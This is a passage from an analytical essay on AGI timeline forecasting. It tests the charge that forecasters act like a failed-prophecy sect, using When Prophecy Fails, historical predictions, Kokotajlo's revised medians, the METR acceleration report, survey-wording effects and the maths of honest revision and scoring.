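That picture comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that beings from other planets sent her messages. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

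According to the three psychologists, the members had avoided publicity until then but now sought it. The psychologists attributed the change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. A person who has given up a job for a prophecy can ease that discomfort by winning converts, because a belief is easier to keep when other people share it.

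### What the archive shows about the flying-saucer group

The theory predicts that recruitment will rise after the failure, so how much the group recruited beforehand matters. Festinger and his colleagues described one brief burst in August and September. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) checked this account against the researchers' notes, some from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. From April 1954, Martin had recorded messages telling her to spread the news. Her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, got one of her warnings into a magazine and announced a book of her teachings. Before the flood was due, members tried to win over some visiting teenagers in what Festinger and Schachter privately called "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

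The psychologists also classified similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and another member spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to the house to sell cemetery plots. The book treats that visit as part of the quiet period, but it cites the hour and a half given to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of energetic recruiting.

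Riecken's part in the story is more damaging, because a researcher's performance led directly to Martin's message about the cancelled flood, the most famous rationalisation in the study of failed prophecy. Martin's followers believed that "Brother Henry", as they called him, had a special spiritual rank, and he encouraged them. When the saucers failed to appear, he pressed the members to admit it, mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. He then came back and declared that all his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and started writing the message.

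The group soon dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up, and none of the twenty-four books of her later teachings defends the prediction. Kelly calls this recanting, which is a little strong. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", the sort of reinterpretation the psychologists described. Although he and Martin gave up the date, they still believed in messages from space and kept the worldview that had produced the prediction. A critic of AGI could fairly cite this as a warning.

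Most researchers who studied other groups found no surge in recruiting. A failed prediction left one Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, and two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that they recruited less after their dates passed. Scholars disagree about how often such groups survive. In an influential review from 1985, J. Gordon Melton concluded that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails". Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find than defunct ones, and says that two of Melton's five examples fell apart at once, one lost many members and the fate of another can't be verified. But the Jehovah's Witnesses are still a large church. Failed dates evidently destroy some movements and only slow others, so critics can't assume that sects carry on unaffected, let alone that AI forecasters do the same.

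AI forecasters had also accepted the original account in *When Prophecy Fails*. A LessWrong post, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, notes that Yudkowsky relied on the book in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". He argued that doubters leave first after a disappointment, which makes the remaining group more extreme on average even if nobody in it has changed their mind. This could happen among AI forecasters whatever happened in Martin's group. If people who stop expecting AGI soon also stop writing about it, the published forecasts will be too early.

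### Sixty years of predicted dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. No such machine existed by either date.

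In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the power of the human brain by 2010. Eleven years later, in *Robot* (1999), he expected robots as intelligent as people by about 2040. The new date was thirty years later, but it was for a different milestone. The earlier prediction was mainly about hardware. Supercomputers reached the speed he had named well before 2010, but he was wrong to expect the software to follow soon afterwards.

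People remember these failed predictions because they are embarrassing, so a fair test of AI forecasts needs predictions that weren't chosen for being wrong. In the 1970s, a survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie suggested that most of his colleagues did not expect human-level AI even by 2014.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. He and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor, because experts judge best on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and nobody predicting human-level AI had ever had such feedback.

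Experts often disagreed by fifty years, but their predictions also showed a cluster. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A cynical explanation is that predicting a machine in twenty years makes today's research look relevant, and the predictor will probably have moved on by the time anybody can check.

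Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had read as "expert" recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Five people, including Kurzweil, Moravec and Good, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

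Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by occupation, and AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his results. Overall, 36% of predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead, so the cluster largely remained. But the figure was 54% for people working specifically on AGI and 27% for other AI researchers. These percentages come from small samples, though the gap is what one would expect if people choose to work on AGI partly because they already think it is fairly close.

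Armstrong and Sotala also tested an accusation known as the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to enjoy it. The evidence for the law is mostly anecdotal. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to the Wired editor Kevin Kelly, who had heard from the roboticist Rodney Brooks about an informal survey by Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds into computers, and compared the dates with the year each predictor would turn seventy.

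The law seems to be false for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the predicted date fell within five years of the predictor's expected death in only 12 of them (22%). AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how long they expected to wait. If forecasters mainly wanted AI to rescue them from death, older forecasters would be expected to predict shorter waits. The law may still hold for uploading, where the hope of personal survival is much more explicit.

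### How a date can honestly recede

A machine that is always twenty years away sounds like a dodge, but somebody can keep making that prediction without contradicting themselves. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment, at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−λt). The median wait is the value of t that makes this one half:

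t = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.69 / λ

With λ at 0.139, or roughly a 13% chance in any given year, the median wait is five years. If five years pass and nothing happens, the forecaster faces the same rate as before, so the median is still five years away. They can say "five years" in 2020, 2025 and 2030 and be consistent each time.

Forecasters can be consistent and still be wrong. A constant five-year median implies a 50% chance that the first five years pass without AGI, a 25% chance for ten years and about a 6% chance for twenty. A longer median takes much longer to discredit. If someone had said "twenty years" every year from 1956, when AI research got its name, until Armstrong and Sotala's paper in 2012, their forecasts would have implied a 14% chance of AGI not arriving in that time. That is about the chance of losing three coin tosses in a row, so the result counts against them, but not heavily.

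The constant rate also requires that the forecaster learn nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that they are unsure of the rate, and think the median wait is equally likely to be five years or fifty. Their overall median is then 13 years. The chance of ten years passing without AGI is 25% if the median wait is five years and 87% if it is fifty. If those ten years do pass without AGI, the forecaster should give the five-year median a probability of about 22% and the fifty-year median 78%, which makes the remaining median wait about 32 years. Their predicted date has moved back by 29 years in a decade, much as Moravec's did.

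If a forecaster is unsure of the yearly chance that AGI arrives, and the only new evidence is that it hasn't, they should push their predicted date back by more than one year for each year that passes. Keeping the date fixed requires some reason to think that AGI is getting more likely each year, such as visible progress.

Forecasters who miss a date and revise it should also lose some credibility, depending on how confident they were. Suppose a bold forecaster gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date and a cautious one gave it 20%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the bold forecaster had given that outcome a 10% chance and the cautious one had given it 80%. This favours the cautious forecaster by 8 to 1, so a listener who had trusted them equally should now put almost 90% of their trust in the cautious one. If the bold forecaster had given only 50%, the ratio would be 1.6 to 1. A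 forecaster should therefore lose little credibility for missing a median date but most of it for missing a near certainty. If they lose none in the second case, it is fair to compare them to a sect.

Another sign of honest revision is that nobody can predict which way new evidence will move the forecast. A forecaster who fully expects to give AGI a 60% chance next month, after reading a forthcoming report, should give it 60% today.

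### Kokotajlo's changing median

Kokotajlo is a good test case for these standards because he has published many dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists them. When a date is given only as a year, the waits below use the middle of that year, as the project does.

| When he said it | Median date | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | 52 years |
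| Early 2020 | About 2050 | 30 years |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 years |
| August 2021 | 2029 | 8 years |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4½ years |
| February 2025 | 2028 | 3½ years |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4½ years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 4½ years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 years |

The early entries are rough. The 2070 date is a guess based on the 30% chance that Kokotajlo gave in 2018 to machines matching human intelligence by 2040, and the November 2020 entry is about a "point of no return", which might come before AGI. The direction is still clear enough. In about four years he moved his date more than forty years earlier, whereas a sect whose dates keep failing moves them later.

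He then kept 2027 as his median from December 2022 until January 2025. Since each year without AGI pushes the median back, he must have thought that progress was making up for the delay. Between January 2025 and January 2026, he moved the median back by about three and a half years. If he had assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI, it would have moved by only one. The other two and a half years or so were a concession that AI was advancing more slowly than he had expected.

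Kokotajlo gave reasons for it. In February 2025 he credited an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. He added that a slowdown in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had probably shaped his intuitions. In August he largely agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI that could complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August. That hadn't happened. The length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, but this was slower than the progress he had thought possible.

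Lifland's median followed a similar path, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then back out to 2035 by November. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted early dates because he thought people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety. But he and Kokotajlo work together and share a model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters.

The forecasters revised their numbers more readily than their published scenario. *AI 2027* stayed centred on 2027 after Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, partly because, as Alexander admitted in *Introducing AI 2027*, "it would be annoying to change". The admission is frank, but an out-of-date year in a title reaches many more people than a correction on a blog.

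The charge of shrugging off failed deadlines doesn't yet apply to Kokotajlo, because the earliest median in the table, 2027, hasn't passed. So far he has revised his dates before they arrived, which is better than explaining them away afterwards, but it means nobody has seen how he reacts to a missed one.

### The return to 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events with their scenario and estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and they reported both figures but led with the less flattering one. At 65%, the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July, new data persuaded them that 75% was about right.

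Their dates then began to move earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward by about a year and a half their median dates for AI that outperforms top experts. They based this mostly on measurements. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also assumed that fully automating coding would require AI that could reliably do tasks lasting three years, but he cut this to one year on the more subjective ground that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

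By August they trusted this method less, because it was unclear what length of task, if any, would amount to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other measures, how much AI speeds up programmers and how much revenue AI companies earn. Their predicted dates moved only slightly earlier, but they felt "somewhat more confident" in them because they thought both the modelling and the evidence had improved.

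Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in the subtitle of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion looked set to happen in 2027 "after all". Their posts use several milestones, so this is not necessarily a return to the old date for AGI.

| Milestone | Meaning | Forecast in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April |
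| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | In November, all the authors thought it likely in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | In November, a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, depending on the author |

Only the last of these is what the project means by AGI. Setting the January median of December 2030 beside the November headline about 2027 compares AGI with automated research, which overstates how much the authors' forecasts have changed, though they have still changed a lot. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, put his median for a superhuman AI researcher at the end of 2028.

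### How much one report can bear

The biggest cause of the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out five days earlier. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) shortened this to say that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

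METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of this acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Lifland and colleagues used this figure, which would put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

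Every step in that calculation is uncertain. Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, which by the same arithmetic implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. METR also called the 80% figure substantially uncertain.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Heaven's complaint about hidden truths is partly fair here, although the people who saw the evidence were independent, took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed the redactions.

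Lifland and colleagues prominently reported how badly their model had done. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. They listed possible explanations but said they had reached no firm conclusion about what went wrong. Martin's followers, by comparison, never told anyone how likely they had thought it was that the saucers would come.

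But it isn't obvious that Lifland and colleagues changed their minds by the right amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report like METR's is five times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The report would then raise a 4% probability that the speed-up is real to about 17%. Lifland and colleagues instead largely took the 1.7 as given and worked out what would follow. That makes sense if they had never trusted the August model much, and they did have other evidence. But if they hadn't trusted the model, they had little reason in August to feel more confident because their modelling had improved.

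They also checked the new date with several simpler methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a date of no later than the end of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and so does extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated. Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on information from Anthropic, so an error in it could affect nearly all of them.

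Many other people shortened their timelines after the same report, including Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Their agreement adds little, for the same reason. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that they had moved in the right direction but complained that they should have listened earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

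If Mowshowitz is right, the forecasters broke the rule that nobody should be able to predict their next revision. Three revisions toward earlier dates within eight months are some evidence for this, though the August one was tiny and Kokotajlo's revisions in 2025 had all been toward later dates. Mowshowitz's complaint is nearly the opposite of the charge that the forecasts are quasi-religious, because he accuses the forecasters of clinging to dates that were too late.

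The November forecast resembles the message about the cancelled flood in one way. It assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, but the forecasters are urging companies to slow it. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, they might say that their warning worked. Unlike Martin's group, however, they stated the condition in advance, and other people could see whether it had been met. Nobody could check how much light the group had spread, but a pause in training at the largest companies would be public and expensive.

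If no such slowdown happens, the end of 2027 will be the first real test of how the forecasters respond to a missed prediction. Suppose one of them gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by then and a doubter gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence would favour the doubter by 90 to 40, a little over 2 to 1. That ought to reduce the forecasters' influence noticeably, but it wouldn't show that their whole approach was worthless.

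### Holding sceptics to their dates

Forecasters can also miss by expecting too little, and over the past year and a half that was the more common mistake. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, as did Todd himself. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. It would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen. This record covers only eighteen months, so it can't show who is right about AGI in 2028 or 2040, but it is a reason not to assume that the slower forecast is the safe one.

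Few sceptics give a date that could prove them wrong. One sceptic did so in an online post in April 2025, predicting that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The sceptic's many reasons included the tiny scores of leading models on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the lack of any clear effect on productivity, and talk of AGI that sounded "way too millennialist".

The date is precise, and it allows nearly five years for a surprise. The rest of the prediction is harder to score, because the sceptic gave no probability and "imminent" could mean almost anything. Their best evidence has also weakened. They had said that failure on ARC-AGI-2 over the following years would be a sign of slow progress, and GPT-6 Astra has since done very well on the next test in the series. The sceptic also said that no score on these puzzles would prove that a system was AGI, so the prediction may well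 come true. But someone who was sure of it in 2025 because of those scores should be less sure now, just as Kokotajlo became less sure of 2027 when AI missed the milestones he was watching.

In August 2025, Kokotajlo put his median at the end of 2029, one day before the sceptic's date, so the two forecasts can be scored against each other. Suppose the sceptic meant a 95% chance that AGI would not arrive by then. If 2030 begins without AGI, the result favours the sceptic by 95 to 50, or about 2 to 1. If AGI has arrived, it favours Kokotajlo by 50 to 5, or 10 to 1. If the two are equally credible, the sceptic is more likely to be right, but an error would count much more heavily against the sceptic, who made the more confident prediction.

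## How the wording of a question moves the predicted date

Forecasters often mean different things by AGI, so we can score the sceptic against Kokotajlo only if both mean the same thing by it. Even when definitions nearly match, a small change in the question can move forecasters' predicted dates by decades.

The clearest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people in autumn 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, though only 15% of those contacted took part. Such surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of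 forecasting methods.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible rather than what anyone would adopt.

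The question about tasks and the question about occupations are nearly equivalent, because occupations are made up of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation. Yet the predicted dates are 69 years apart. Depending on the question cited, a journalist could truthfully report that AI researchers expect machines to surpass people within a generation, or that they expect hardly anyone now working to live to see it.

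AI Impacts had found the same gap before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first wave of the survey, in which 352 researchers took part and the combined forecast for full automation of labour was 122 years away.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

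Grace and colleagues don't know why the wording changes the predicted date, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before the question about all occupations, they had asked about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had asked each person to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon may find the obstacles to automation easier to imagine than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Some people may also have associated occupations with physical work, or answered about adoption despite the instructions.

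Another difference is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The others may have allowed for a war or a collapse. This difference can hardly explain most of the gap, unless researchers think such a catastrophe is very likely.

The gap is much smaller for early dates. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. But if the two events would happen at about the same time, at least one of the 50% dates is badly wrong, and the survey doesn't show which.

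### A probability for a year, or a year for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied how they asked for a date. They asked half the researchers how likely a milestone was by fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. They asked the other half when the milestone's probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the group given years put the 50% point 34 years away, while the group given probabilities put it 17 years away.

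The wording may move the date because each version contains a hint. Mentioning a date fifty years away makes a long wait seem normal, while asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines one group's 2040 with another's 2057.

The predicted date also depends on statistical choices. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers give a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance that machines will do every task by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's predicted date, although two of the three think machines probably won't do every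 task by then.

The curve they used, a gamma distribution, also approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the belief that the milestone may never come. When a researcher has answered only about the next fifty years, the curve's values around 2116 are extrapolation.

The surveys are more useful for detecting changes in opinion than for dating AGI, because their wording stays nearly the same between waves. In 2022 the combined forecast for every task was 37 years away. A year later, even the group that gave later dates forecast 34 years.

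AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in a newer wave in December 2024. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The researchers here had a fairly clear question and still seem to have been off by about 28 years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a looser version of the question in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and skilled forecasters who answer new questions every month. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Counting AI's help probably explains some of the difference, though the two surveys also asked different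 people.

### Three forecasts of "AGI"

LEAP's organisers asked about AGI itself in spring 2026. They defined it as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

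The word "every" pushes these dates back, because one occupation that is hard to automate is enough to delay AGI. If there were only ten such occupations, and each independently had a 93% chance of meeting the standard by 2040, the chance that all ten did would be 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. In reality, an advance in one would often help in the others, so the effect would be weaker. The requirement that the system be on sale also matters, because a company that kept such a system for its own research, roughly as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*, would not have AGI by this definition.

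The 2050 date assumes that AGI will exist before 2100. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that was 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 was about 40%, or less likely than not. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance on that assumption has to reach 50/80, or 62.5%. The experts put it at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so it passes 62.5% in about 2057. This date is rough, because it combines the median answers to separate questions, but it is the one to compare with an ordinary median date.

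The institute asked whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not whether it would exist. The forecast can therefore be scored by counting votes, but it mixes people's beliefs about AI with their beliefs about the panel. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through a similar question from 2025 about progress by 2030. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think the panel would recognise it 90% of the time if it happened and mistakenly report it 20% of the time if progress was slower. The chance that the panel reports rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

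The institute had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid". It reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the text after readers complained. In reply to the blogger titotal, the researchers said they wanted questions they could score objectively, since people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. That is a good reason to ask how the panel will vote, but the researchers could also ask people what they expect to happen, as titotal suggested.

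The State of AI Report 2026 has a much simpler forecast, which reads in full, "AGI 2027." The investor Nathan Benaich (2026) publishes this annual review with his firm, Air Street Capital, and ends each edition with predictions for the next twelve months. The AGI forecast is the last of nine in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Most of the nine are specific, such as the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents.

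Under the report's own rules, a prediction should have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. The AGI 2027 prediction has only a deadline. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 Prediction Be Scored?"), Lee (2026) judges it the only one of the report's nine predictions that can't be graded. A year from now, one reader could say that AGI had arrived and another that it was far off, and neither could prove the other wrong. By Jensen Huang's definition, AGI had arrived a month before the report came out.

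Lee also defends leaving AGI undefined, arguing that this may be more honest because nobody agrees what AGI is and choosing a definition largely determines the predicted date. But this argument supports withholding a date rather than publishing one without saying what event it refers to.

Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting website Metaculus when the first general AI system will be announced, and about 1,800 people have made predictions. The criteria, which the prediction market Manifold reproduces, require a single unified system to pass several tests. One is a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the system exchanges text, images and audio with judges who try to expose it as a machine. On 15 March 2026 the median prediction was September 2032, according to a copy of the page kept by Longterm Wiki. Five months earlier it had been October 2033.

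Metaculus also has an easier question, from Anthony (2020), about a "weakly general" system. In October 2025 its median was August 2027, about six years before the date for the harder question. Anyone quoting Metaculus on general AI could cite either date.

| Forecast | What counts as AGI | Date | How someone could score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Beats strong professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Count the panel's votes |
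| Metaculus | One system that passes a long Turing test and the other set tests | September 2032, as of March 2026 | Run the tests on an announced system |
| State of AI Report | Not defined | 2027 | No agreed method |

The 23-year gap between the first and last of these dates is therefore a poor measure of disagreement about AI. Benaich and the LEAP experts might expect the same systems in 2028 and disagree only about what to call them.

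### How a distribution becomes a deadline

Even a carefully defined forecast loses most of its content when a reporter has room for only one number. In October 2025 the Daily Mail ran a headline about scientists revealing "the exact date when technology will surpass human intelligence". Metaculus displayed the story beside Barnett's question, where the forecasters' range that month was October 2028 to June 2045.

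In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction of five articles about its forecasts that had appeared in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror. The project had just released a new forecasting model, and several headlines presented the result as a postponement. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

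Reporters at the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror implied that the forecasters had been confident of 2027, which they never were. Four publications, including the Guardian and the Mirror but not Inc, also compared two different kinds of number, the old modal year of 2027 and the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. They attributed that date to Kokotajlo, although the website used Lifland's inputs by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did.

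A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2029. If a reporter quotes the mode one year and the median the next, readers will think the predicted date has slipped by two years, even though the forecast hasn't changed.

Running a model on median inputs can produce yet another date. Suppose building AGI takes two stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so the model gives a total of four years. But the nine equally likely combinations add up to 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, with a median of 10. The chance that at least one stage takes nine years is five in nine, and the median inputs leave this possibility out.

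The reporters were right that Kokotajlo now expected AGI later. His median date had moved back by about two and a half years since *AI 2027* appeared, but comparing his old mode with his new median makes the shift look like three and a half. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) list predictions of AGI in a table, where the entry for Kokotajlo and his co-authors is just "2027". Most of the other entries are short ranges of years, and none has a probability or a definition. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane mention in the text that not everything in Kokotajlo and his co-authors' scenario need happen in 2027, but anyone who copies the table will lose that caveat. They also describe the trend in predicted dates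 as one "toward a closer deadline".

### Why forecasters should still give dates

A prediction that AGI is coming soon, or that it is a long way off, can never be shown to be wrong. The State of AI Report (2026) says, in discussing its own record, that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. They marked it a miss in 2019, although by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Without a time limit, they could have claimed a success. Of the 69 predictions they have graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Since they grade themselves, the strict hit rate of 48% is a safer guide than the 57% they get by giving half credit for partial hits.

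A failed prediction can be informative if it set a threshold. One 2025 prediction was that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that spending on advertising aimed at agents would reach $5 billion. Neither happened. Lee considers this the most useful of that year's predictions because it shows that people had begun to shop through agents, but that the amounts were still small.

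Putting dates on predictions has also shown that some people expected too little. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% before the year began and 94% by September. If he had predicted only that AI would get much better at mathematics, he would have been right but learned nothing from it.

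LEAP's members could check one of their forecasts even sooner. In the spring of 2026 they predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, and the median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The same experts' date for AGI may not be testable for decades. This defence of dated forecasts therefore works best for near, narrow milestones and doesn't cover "AGI 2027".

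### Better questions and better scores

Forecasters can avoid much of the confusion by dating several defined milestones instead of AGI, as the AI Futures Project now does for automated coding and automated research. If two people agree about each milestone but disagree about AGI, they disagree about what the word means. The State of AI Report contains a better version of its own AGI prediction. It predicts that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power, though "beat" would still need a definition.

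Survey organisers can also keep giving differently worded questions to random groups, as Grace and colleagues did. This doesn't remove the effect of wording, but it lets them measure it, which they couldn't do with only one version of each question.

Publishing a full distribution, including the chance that the milestone never comes, lets other people score the forecast properly. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces q. The score they should expect is

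p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the probability a forecaster announces, and it is smallest when they announce what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 if they say so and a worse score of 0.40 if they claim to be certain it will happen. Exaggerating may win them attention, but it will make their forecasts less accurate on average.

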